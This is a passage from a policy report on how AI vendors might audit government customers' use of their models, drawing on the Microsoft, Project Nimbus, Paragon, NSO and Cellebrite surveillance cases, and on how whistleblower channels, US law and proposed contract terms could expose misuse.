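The new rule on remote access to chips may not cover remote access to AI services. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting a foreigner use it on an American server, provided the foreigner can't download it. The new rule doesn't clearly change that for a company that sells a model's answers rather than time on its chips. It also removes an export category for AI model weights that BIS created in January 2025 under a rule it never enforced. A foreign police force that used an American chatbot to track journalists might not need an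 export license. DoD's use of a model within the United States is not an export at all.

### Writing refusal into an AI contract

BIS treats a blocked inspection as a result with consequences, and this is the part of its system most worth copying. It would suit AI contracts because a vendor that can rarely prove what a customer did with a model can still easily prove, for example, that it asked to see a log on March 1 and had not seen it by April 30.

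Consequences for refusing an inspection also make a refusal more informative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer is violating its contract. If 60% of violators and 10% of honest customers would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises the estimate to 40%. Now suppose a customer that refuses loses access to new models, and only 2% of honest customers still refuse. If violators refuse as often as before, a refusal raises the estimate to about 77%. Some violators will open the log instead of refusing, which lets the auditor read it.

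A contract could give the auditor the same three ratings BIS uses and restrict the customer in stages after an "unverified" rating. For example, if the auditor still has no access after 60 days, the customer might lose the right to add accounts, and after 120 days it might lose access to new models. These restrictions should take effect automatically, since BIS's staff often failed to act when the next step depended on them. All the restrictions should end once the auditor completes the inspection, as BIS's did for WuXi's units. A notice that an inspection is incomplete should state that nobody has found misuse.

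This should work reasonably well for a commercial customer that depends on the vendor's service, because the vendor controls something the customer wants, just as BIS controls something a Chinese factory wants.

### When the customer is the vendor's own government

DoD is in a much stronger position to refuse an inspection than a Chinese factory is, because a ministry decides whether inspectors can enter the factory, while DoD makes that decision for itself. It can usually give a good reason for refusing, since the log may be classified.

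That makes DoD's refusals hard to interpret. If 90% of honest offices and 95% of violators would refuse a vendor's employee, a refusal raises an estimated 10% chance of violation only to about 10.5%. A refusal is more informative if the parties choose an inspector whom DoD has little reason to refuse, such as an inspector general's auditor with the right clearance. If only 5% of honest offices but 60% of violators would refuse that person, a refusal raises the estimate to about 57%.

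Penalizing DoD for refusing an inspection is harder, because it can switch to another vendor and has already blacklisted Anthropic. Like the Russian companies on the Entity List, a customer that can do without the supplier has little reason to allow an inspection. DoD would have fewer alternatives if every vendor had the same inspection clause, but competitors that agreed on one could face antitrust questions.

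The consequence for blocking an inspection would therefore have to come from another part of the government. The contract could require the inspector to notify the congressional armed services and intelligence committees, in classified form if necessary, when DoD has blocked an inspection for 60 days. Unlike a vendor, the committees can summon officials and Congress can withhold money. The committees might ignore the notice, but they would not need proof of surveillance to ask why DoD had not admitted an inspector with a Top Secret clearance.

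## Investigating a government customer: cases from cloud services and spyware

A vendor that suspects a government customer of breaking its terms can't summon officials or search their offices. Microsoft faced this limit in 2025 when it investigated whether an Israeli intelligence unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance. Makers of phone-hacking tools have faced accusations that the police forces and spy agencies that buy their tools have misused them. These cases are the closest available evidence of what an AI vendor could find out about a government customer.

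### Microsoft's first review

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation from Microsoft under standard commercial terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier in 2025, the Associated Press and the Guardian reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft employees and members of the public then raised concerns with the company.

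Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms, or that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies.

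The review reportedly had a more serious weakness. According to Arab News, The Guardian later reported that the review's conclusion relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States had begun to doubt what those staff had told them. Several of the employees who managed projects with the intelligence unit had posted online that they had served in it or were reservists. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, but interviews are a poor way to find a breach if the people who know most about the customer's work have reasons to keep quiet.

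If such a review would catch one breach in four, a clean result lowers an observer's estimated chance of a breach only from 20% to about 16%.

### What the journalists found

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

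The project dates to a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander at the time, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, customized area within Azure. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour." Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

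The documents suggested that the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services. They also could not tell from the total what the files contained, since the same space would hold about 5 million hours of video at 2.3 gigabytes an hour. They had to learn from people who knew the project that it held phone calls.

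Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. A company spokesperson said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that Microsoft had never been aware of the surveillance. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily have guessed. The unit had told them that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio.

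### The second review

Microsoft opened another review on August 15, this time hiring the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to read customers' content in this kind of investigation.

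These records supported part of the story. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the review had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Press reports often describe this more strongly, as a finding that the military had used Azure for mass surveillance. Microsoft has never published the evidence.

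Business records can support a case like this because a cloud provider has to measure usage to charge for it. For example, if one account is billed for thousands of terabytes of storage and large amounts of speech transcription, it is more likely to hold an archive of phone calls than office email. The bill does not identify the people on the calls, and court-approved wiretaps with a warrant for each person would generate similar charges on a smaller scale.

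Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had relied partly on sources outside Microsoft who had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft already had some of the usage information, but its first review had not connected it to a breach. The journalists told the company which customer, country and kind of data to look for.

On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The rest of the relationship continued, including cybersecurity work.

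The unit had probably moved the archive off Microsoft's cloud by then. According to GeekWire, the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft stopped its services from supporting the project, but it could not make the customer delete the recordings or stop using them.

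### Developments in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, would step down at the end of the month. The National (2026) reported that the announcement praised the subsidiary's growth and gave no hint of a dispute. A protest group founded by former employees accused the company of trying to suppress the matter.

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* gives a different account of the departure. According to the Israeli business newspaper, a team from Microsoft's headquarters had visited Israel a few weeks earlier to examine the subsidiary's sales to the Ministry of Defense. The team was investigating military units beyond Unit 8200 and a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's products. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and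 Microsoft France took over supervision of the office. Microsoft declined to comment on the report, which relied on unnamed sources.

Microsoft closed the case in June with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. The summary does not mention any other military units or Haimovich. Among other changes, Microsoft promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them, repeat checks when a project or a conflict changes, and provide a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

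Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, which could help with a problem that affected the first review. An employee with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling the head office, and so may give an investigator an incomplete answer without lying.

The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale, and that military computing units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

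### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon had signed contracts that reportedly give them much less power over the customer. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, they supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military.

Google says its terms of service and acceptable-use policy apply to Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Those terms prohibit uses that violate people's legal rights or can cause serious harm. But according to an Israeli government summary of the contract, reported in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies. Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential.

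In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that included a finalized version of the contract. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, The Wire's republication of the investigation, reports that the deal forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks the companies' own terms. A company that cut off service would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to the Finance Ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. In practice this is close to "any lawful use," with the customer's own law as the standard.

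Google called the accusations false and told Android Authority that a request for proposals, the document in which a government invites bids, "does not reflect a final contract" (*Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'*, 2025). That reply addresses only the bidding documents, and the reporters say they also saw the finalized contract. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said that it did not discuss its relationships with customers without their consent and did not "have visibility into their workloads." Israel's Finance Ministry denied that it makes companies break the law, but said that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests.

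Before Google won the contract, its staff predicted in a confidential report that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the cloud, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A consultancy Google hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive government information they could not share with the company. If OpenAI's cleared staff at DoD were bound by a similar rule, they would be of little use for verification.

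The contract reportedly also makes it harder for courts to investigate. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel, the company must send the Israeli government a payment whose amount corresponds to that country's telephone code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for an order from the United States (+1) and 3,900 shekels for one from Italy (+39). Amazon denied having any process for evading confidentiality orders, and Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations.

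Neither Google nor Amazon has announced an investigation of how Israel uses Nimbus. The EFF wrote to both companies about the risks in late 2024. More than a year and a half later, it reported that Amazon had never replied and that Google had repeatedly promised an answer but taken no meaningful action. The EFF acknowledges that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not emerged for all the companies involved, but argues that they should act on credible risks because by the time misuse is leaked, the harm has already happened. If the reported terms are accurate, Google and Amazon would find it hard to do so, because they gave up the power to suspend service when they signed.

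Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted terms that Microsoft would not.

### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, an American-owned Israeli company, makes Graphite, spyware that can read messages on a target's phone. Paragon's terms prohibited customers from illegally targeting journalists and other members of civil society. Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services were both customers.

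On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp announced that it had disrupted a Paragon campaign against about 90 users. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had helped WhatsApp investigate. The people WhatsApp warned included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and people who worked for an Italian group that rescues migrants at sea.

Paragon could not look up who had targeted Cancellato. The Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, Copasir, later explained that operators log in to Graphite with a username and password, and that each use leaves a detailed record. These records are kept in an audit log on a server that the customer controls and Paragon cannot access, though the customer cannot delete entries from the log.

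Paragon says it offered the Italian government and parliament a way to establish whether anyone had used its system against the journalist, and that it ended its Italian contracts when the authorities declined. Italian officials said they refused because they did not want a foreign private company examining the secret services' data. They also disputed that Paragon alone had ended the contracts, saying the decision was mutual.

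Italy had a serious reason to refuse, because a log of spyware targets would be extremely valuable to a foreign government, and nearly any intelligence service would want to keep a supplier from seeing it. But Copasir could examine the records without giving them to Paragon. Its members inspected the databases and audit logs at both services and reported in June 2025 that the services had used Graphite, with legal authorization, on two of the rescue activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia. They found no evidence that either service had targeted Cancellato.

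The inspection answered a factual question about the activists that Paragon could not have answered on its own. Whether Italy had kept its contract remained unsettled, because Paragon's ban covered illegal targeting and Copasir considered the surveillance of the activists lawful. Paragon might have interpreted the ban more strictly, but it would have needed the case files to make that argument.

The logs also covered only the two Italian services. A foreign customer of Paragon might have targeted Cancellato, but Copasir had no right to inspect logs outside Italy. Paragon had a contract with every possible suspect, so it could have asked them all to open their logs. A full investigation would have needed both Copasir's power to inspect logs and Paragon's ability to ask every customer for access.

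A week after the committee's report, Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhones of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and a second European journalist. It linked both attacks to the same Paragon customer but did not identify the customer. The evidence came from the victims' phones, so Citizen Lab did not need anyone to give it access to logs.

### NSO Group

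NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, has a longer record of investigating customers. Its contracts allow customers to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crime. NSO says that the system keeps a log that customers can't alter, and that they must open it to NSO during an investigation. A customer that refuses can lose access to Pegasus.

Under that clause, a refusal is a reason to act, much as a blocked inspection is for the US Commerce Department. NSO still has to suspect a particular customer before it asks for the log, and that suspicion has often come from outside the company. In July 2021, the nonprofit Forbidden Stories, Amnesty International and 17 news organizations published an investigation based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, which they said belonged to people of interest to NSO's clients. NSO disputed what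 the list was. Later that month, an NSO employee told NPR that the company was investigating some customers and had temporarily suspended several.

In a report published that June, NSO had said that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, and that this had cost it more than $100 million in revenue. According to court papers unsealed in November 2024, it had cut off ten customers for abuse. NSO has an interest in appearing strict. It has usually not named the customers or published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how many customers it wrongly cleared.

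The court papers came from a lawsuit that WhatsApp filed in 2019, after attackers used its service to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones. The papers also cast doubt on NSO's longstanding claim that its customers operated Pegasus and that it had no access to the information they collected. According to WhatsApp's filings, which drew on testimony from NSO employees, a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did everything else. NSO replied that its clients alone operate the system.

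Both accounts could be accurate. NSO might have been unable to read the stolen messages even though its technology carried out the steps that infected each phone. But a company that designs and maintains that process could build in a check of each number before an attack, or an alert when a customer targets unusually many people. The filings suggest that NSO's limited view of its customers was partly a design choice, though they do not prove that its staff knew who the targets were. An AI vendor that says it cannot see how a government uses its model should likewise be asked whether the limit is technical or contractual.

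### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells police forces equipment that unlocks phones and copies their contents. It requires customers to use the equipment lawfully. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used the equipment on the phones of a journalist and activists, and had then installed separate spyware on some of the phones.

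The journalist, Slaviša Milanov, had left his phone at a police station during what seemed to be a routine traffic stop in February 2024. He noticed afterwards that some settings had changed and asked Amnesty to examine the phone. Its researchers found traces of Cellebrite's product and of spyware they had not seen before, which they named NoviSpy.

After investigating the allegations, Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had decided to stop "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products. It did not publish its findings or say whether it had obtained any records from the police or relied on Amnesty's evidence. Three days later, Amnesty published another case, in which the authorities had used a Cellebrite product to unlock a student protester's phone on December 25, 2024. That was nine days after Amnesty's first report, so public exposure had evidently not been enough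 to stop the practice.

### How the breaches came to light

The table includes Nimbus for comparison, although neither company has announced an inquiry.

| Case | What prompted the inquiry | What the vendor could examine | Published finding | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first review | News reports and employees' concerns | Staff interviews and documents | No breach found | No service cut off |
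| Microsoft, second review | Journalists with leaked documents | Business records, but no customer content | Evidence for parts of the reporting | Disabled some services |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus | No announced inquiry | Very little, by Google's own forecast | None | None announced |
| Paragon, Italy | WhatsApp and Citizen Lab | Audit logs, if Italy agreed | None from Paragon, since Italy refused | Ended the contracts, by its own account |
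| NSO, July 2021 | Journalists and Amnesty | Audit logs, if the customer opened them | None | Reportedly suspended several customers |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Amnesty | Unknown | None | Stopped some customers' use |

None of the five inquiries began with the vendor's own monitoring. Journalists prompted three, with help from Amnesty in NSO's case. Amnesty's researchers prompted the Cellebrite inquiry, and WhatsApp and Citizen Lab prompted Paragon's. Microsoft reportedly extended its investigation to other Israeli units without waiting for an exposé about each, but only after the Guardian's reporting had shown it where to start.

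People inside Microsoft supplied some of the evidence the company acted on, although it did so only after a newspaper had published that evidence. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes Microsoft's actions to outside journalism rather than to internal criticism or whistleblowing. But employees' complaints contributed to the first review, and the journalists whose reporting led to the second had internal Microsoft documents and sources at the company.

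The count is weak evidence of how often vendors' monitoring works. Even if these five inquiries were a random sample, the true share that begin with monitoring could be as high as 45%. The sample is also biased, because the public learns mainly about breaches that journalists and researchers uncover. Suppose government customers break their terms 100 times. Vendors detect 20 of the breaches and settle them privately, outsiders expose another 5, and nobody discovers the other 75. The public record would then contain only the five breaches that outsiders exposed, just as it would if vendors had detected none.

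Undetected breaches also probably differ from the known ones. In four of the five inquiries, either journalists and human-rights groups were already watching the customer closely, or the targets had reason to have their phones examined. An agency that quietly analyzed the records of people with no public profile would be less likely to be noticed in either way.

AI analysis would be even harder for outsiders to discover. Milanov and Pellegrino had phones that a laboratory could examine, and WhatsApp could detect attacks that passed through its own service. An agency that uses a model to analyze purchased location data leaves no such traces, so someone who works for the agency or the vendor is most likely to expose a breach.

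## Setting up whistleblower channels

An analyst who runs forbidden searches knows the most about them, including their purpose. Vendors' engineers with security clearances, such as those OpenAI may send to military commands, might notice that someone has connected the model to an unfamiliar database of phone locations. An integrator's employee might be ordered to build that connection. Whom each of them may lawfully tell depends on their employer, whether the facts are classified, and whether the work is for an intelligence agency.

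### Who may receive a report

A whistleblower may share classified facts only with someone who has the right clearance and a need to know them. Classification doesn't make it illegal to report wrongdoing, but it rules out journalists and most of a vendor's own managers as recipients of those facts.

| Who reports | Unclassified facts | Classified facts | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | Chain of command, an inspector general or Congress | The same, if cleared to hear it | 10 U.S.C. 1034 |
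| Civilian DoD employee | The same, plus the Office of Special Counsel, and the press if no law forbids it | An inspector general or the Special Counsel, and Congress in some cases | Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Vendor's or integrator's employee | Seven kinds of recipient listed in 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Any of the seven who is cleared to hear it | 10 U.S.C. 4701 |
| Civilian or contractor at an intelligence agency | A supervisor, the agency's head, an inspector general or the intelligence committees | The same, by secure means | 50 U.S.C. 3234 |

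The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, protects federal employees from reprisals. But government users may soon face more pressure to keep quiet. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reports that the Trump administration was considering a drastic expansion of nondisclosure agreements at federal agencies.

Section 4701, printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, lets contractor staff report to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, GAO, a DoD employee who oversees the contract, a law enforcement official, or a court or grand jury. They may also report to someone at the contractor who is responsible for handling misconduct.

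That last option gives a vendor's engineer a lawful way to report to the vendor. If the facts are classified, the vendor needs a compliance officer who is cleared to hear them, and it should appoint one before a problem arises. An integrator's employee can report to the integrator in the same way. Reporting to the vendor would be risky, because the law appears to cover only reports to officials at the employee's own company.

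An engineer who approaches a congressional committee on her own may have more legal protection than her employer would have in answering the committee's request. An executive order of November 20, 2026 requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests and to follow its instructions on what to withhold, according to *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026). A company that doesn't comply could lose its contracts. Tillipman calls the order clearly unconstitutional. She also points out that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress but does not protect a contractor from termination for answering a committee's request.

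### When an employer retaliates

Suppose an integrator fires an engineer after she reports illegal surveillance on a DoD contract. Under section 4701 she has three years to complain to DoD's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if she agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the integrator to rehire her with back pay. If the agency refuses, or hasn't issued an order within 210 days of her complaint (longer if she agreed to an extension), she can sue the integrator and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

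This remedy is real but slow, and the department she accused makes the first decision. The law also allows a reprisal if a DoD official requires it through a mandatory order within the official's authority. A request to the integrator is not enough, but an order to remove her from a secure building might qualify.

Section 4701 may also not protect reports about the AI deals, because it covers reports about contracts and grants. DoD made its July 2025 agreements with the vendors as other transaction agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. Federal law describes these as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants." A court might read "contract" broadly enough to include them, but an employer could plausibly argue that the law doesn't apply.

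A parallel law for other agencies, section 4712 in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, lists nearly the same recipients and remedies. It states that it creates no new right to disclose classified information.

The False Claims Act is of limited use here. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has cheated the government out of money, and keep part of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%. If DoD breaks a vendor's surveillance ban, nobody has submitted a false bill to the government. But the act could apply if an integrator secretly switched off monitoring and still charged DoD for it.

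### A broken contract or a broken law

Section 4701 protects a report about a "violation of law, rule, or regulation" related to a DoD contract, but breaking a usage restriction may not violate any law. Suppose DoD lawfully buys the location records of two million Americans and analyzes them with a model whose contract forbids such analysis. An engineer who reports this may have no statutory protection, even though this is exactly the use the vendor wanted to prevent.

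She could try the law's other grounds. One is "abuse of authority," which includes an arbitrary use of authority inconsistent with "the successful performance of a Department contract." An official who knowingly ignores a signed term arguably fits that definition. DoD would answer that "performance" means the vendor delivering what DoD bought, and that a project its lawyers approved is not arbitrary. "Gross mismanagement" of a contract raises similar problems. A "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" could cover a weapon that fires at the wrong people, but a database of phone locations would be hard to fit under that ground.

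| What the employee reports | Protected under section 4701, outside intelligence work? |
|---|---|
| DoD intercepts Americans' calls without a required court order | Yes |
| DoD analyzes lawfully bought data despite the vendor's ban | Uncertain |
| An office skips a register entry that only the contract requires | Probably not |
| An office skips a register entry that a DoD regulation also requires | Probably yes |

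The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that her information is evidence of a violation. She can be wrong about the law, and few engineers could say whether a particular data purchase required a warrant. But if she writes in her report that the project is legal and merely breaks the contract, she can no longer argue that she believed there was a violation.

The wording of the restriction therefore affects how safely someone can report a breach. OpenAI tied most of its limits to existing law, so a breach will often also be illegal, which protects the person who reports it. Anthropic's ban also covered some lawful surveillance, and an employee who reported that surveillance would be less protected. Copying the restriction into a DoD directive would make it easier for an inspector general to pursue a breach, and would probably also protect the person who reports it.

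### Intelligence work

Section 4701 does not apply to intelligence agencies, which include the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It also does not protect an intelligence agency's contractors when they report on the agency's activities or on something they discovered while working for it. Reports of domestic surveillance with an AI model are quite likely to fall under this exception.

A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids reprisals against intelligence employees and contractor staff who use approved channels to report problems such as violations of law, mismanagement and abuse of authority. But it leaves enforcement to the president, so a fired engineer cannot count on the right to sue and have a jury trial that section 4701 provides.

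Another law governs how an "urgent concern" about classified intelligence work reaches Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the director of national intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible, but the acting director, following Justice Department advice, did not forward it in time. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed but did not describe it. Congress received the complaint about two weeks later.

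The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) passed the Senate on May 21 and is now in the House. The bill, whose text is in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), would delete the intelligence exception from section 4701 and its civilian counterpart. It would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, and stop officials from asking contractors to retaliate.

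The Senate's text would protect contractors themselves as well as their staff. If an integrator dropped a vendor for reporting illegal surveillance, the vendor might be able to sue the integrator, but it still could not use this law to sue DoD for blacklisting it. The text also keeps the phrase "law, rule, or regulation," so it would remain uncertain whether reporting only a breach of contract is protected.

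The House debated the bill on November 30 but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The House was considering an amended version, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026), so the final text may differ from the Senate's.

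### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff at companies that develop the most advanced models when they report violations of that law or dangers that reach a "catastrophic" threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A secret database about journalists would fall far below it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so SB 53 gives very little protection to someone reporting misuse by DoD.

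The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chuck Grassley, would protect whistleblowers who report violations of federal law in the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, and it doesn't limit this to use by their own employer. An engineer could report a customer's illegal surveillance to a law enforcement agency, Congress or her own manager. She could also report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. If her employer retaliated, she could recover her job and twice her lost pay.

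Even so, lawful surveillance that broke only the contract would usually fall outside the bill, unless it created such a danger. The bill has no procedure for classified information and protects only lawful disclosures. It probably doesn't cover DoD's own analysts, since it regulates employers engaged in commerce. As of early June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action on the bill since its referral to a committee in May 2025. Later that month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, Sayidali and colleagues report.

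The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act, which can include misuse by a customer. For example, an employee could report with protection that a police force had used an AI system to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, which the act bans. A report of a breach of the vendor's terms alone would not normally be protected. The act could narrow this gap once its duties for high-risk systems apply, because customers using those systems will have to follow the provider's instructions for use. But the act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the directive does not override the rules on classified information.

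### Whether tips find what audits miss

The best-known figures on tips come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded their employers. Examiners investigated and closed the cases between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026).

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's latest occupational fraud study, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. The previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), also put tips at 43%, more than three times the share of the next most common method, so no other method, including internal audit, can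 have found more than about 14% of those cases. In the 2018 edition, ACFE reported 40% for tips and 15% for internal audit.

These figures are shares of detected frauds, so they don't show what fraction of all frauds gets detected. But they are good evidence that people inside an organization notice things its auditors miss.

Tips are probably rarer in secret government programs than in these companies. A company usually wants to catch an employee who is stealing from it, while an agency's leaders may have ordered the surveillance and its lawyers may have approved it. Customers and vendors supplied about a third of the fraud tips, but outsiders would rarely notice secret surveillance with an AI model.

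A breach is also more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 55% when 40 people know. An agency that restricts the project to five people lowers the chance to about 10%. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because one reassuring memo from a lawyer could persuade all 40 to stay silent.

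A whistleblower channel is a poor substitute for an audit, and a lack of reports is only weak evidence that the restrictions are being honored. The channel is useful because one report can direct an auditor to the right office and month, even if the office used an account missing from the vendor's logs.

### A channel the parties could write into a contract

Existing law gives people places to report, but it generally gives the vendor no right to learn that anyone has done so. A contract could add terms like these:

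1. Two named people may receive reports about any program that uses the model. One works for DoD's inspector general and the other for a congressional intelligence or armed services committee. Both hold the necessary clearances.
2. Anyone who uses, maintains or connects the model may report a suspected breach of a usage restriction, whether or not it also breaks a law. Integrators must give their own staff and subcontractors the same right.
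3. The recipient acknowledges the report within three working days and has the relevant usage logs preserved immediately.
4. By the fifth of each month, the inspector general's office sends the vendor an unclassified count of new allegations under each restriction, even if the count is zero.
5. An investigator decides within 90 days whether the evidence supports the allegation. The next monthly notice gives the vendor the result, and an unfinished case goes to the committee.
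6. For two years after a report, DoD may not suspend the person's clearance or site access without the inspector general's prior review. In an emergency, the review may follow within ten days.
7. The person's employer keeps paying them during any suspension.

DoD cannot commit an inspector general or a congressional committee by contract, so each would have to agree to take part. The defense secretary can stop some of the inspector general's investigations, which is one reason to include a recipient outside the department.

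Suppose an integrator's engineer reports on March 3 that an office has connected the model to purchased phone data. The investigator preserves the log that day. On April 5 the vendor receives a notice with the entries "surveillance, 1" and "autonomous weapons, 0." The vendor does not learn which office or engineer is involved, but it knows there is a complaint to ask about. As the 2019 complaint showed, telling the right people only that a complaint exists can make it harder to suppress.

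The fixed date makes it harder to identify the engineer. If DoD sent the notice the morning after her report and only four contractors had access to the project, her managers could easily guess who had complained. Monthly notices reduce this risk, but they can't remove it when so few people have access.

The clearance terms deal with a threat that employment law handles badly. An engineer who loses her clearance can't do classified work, even if her employer supports her. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking clearances as a reprisal, including those of contractor staff. But since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have been very reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions. A vendor can't restore her clearance, but it can keep paying her and give her unclassified work.

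A vendor that wants its engineers to report a customer should also remove terms from its own agreements that make them afraid to report anything. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

### Leaks, false reports and command authority

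DoD's most serious objection is that encouraging insiders to report could lead to leaks. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents in 2013. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that most of what he took had nothing to do with programs affecting Americans' privacy. But his documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that this collection had been unlawful.

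The Snowden case is a reason to have a secure channel that people trust. An analyst who can take one file to a cleared investigator has less reason to take thousands to a newspaper. Each new recipient adds some risk, but these two recipients would come from offices that already handle secrets. The vendor would receive only numbers and results. A determined leaker could ignore the channel, as they can the existing ones.

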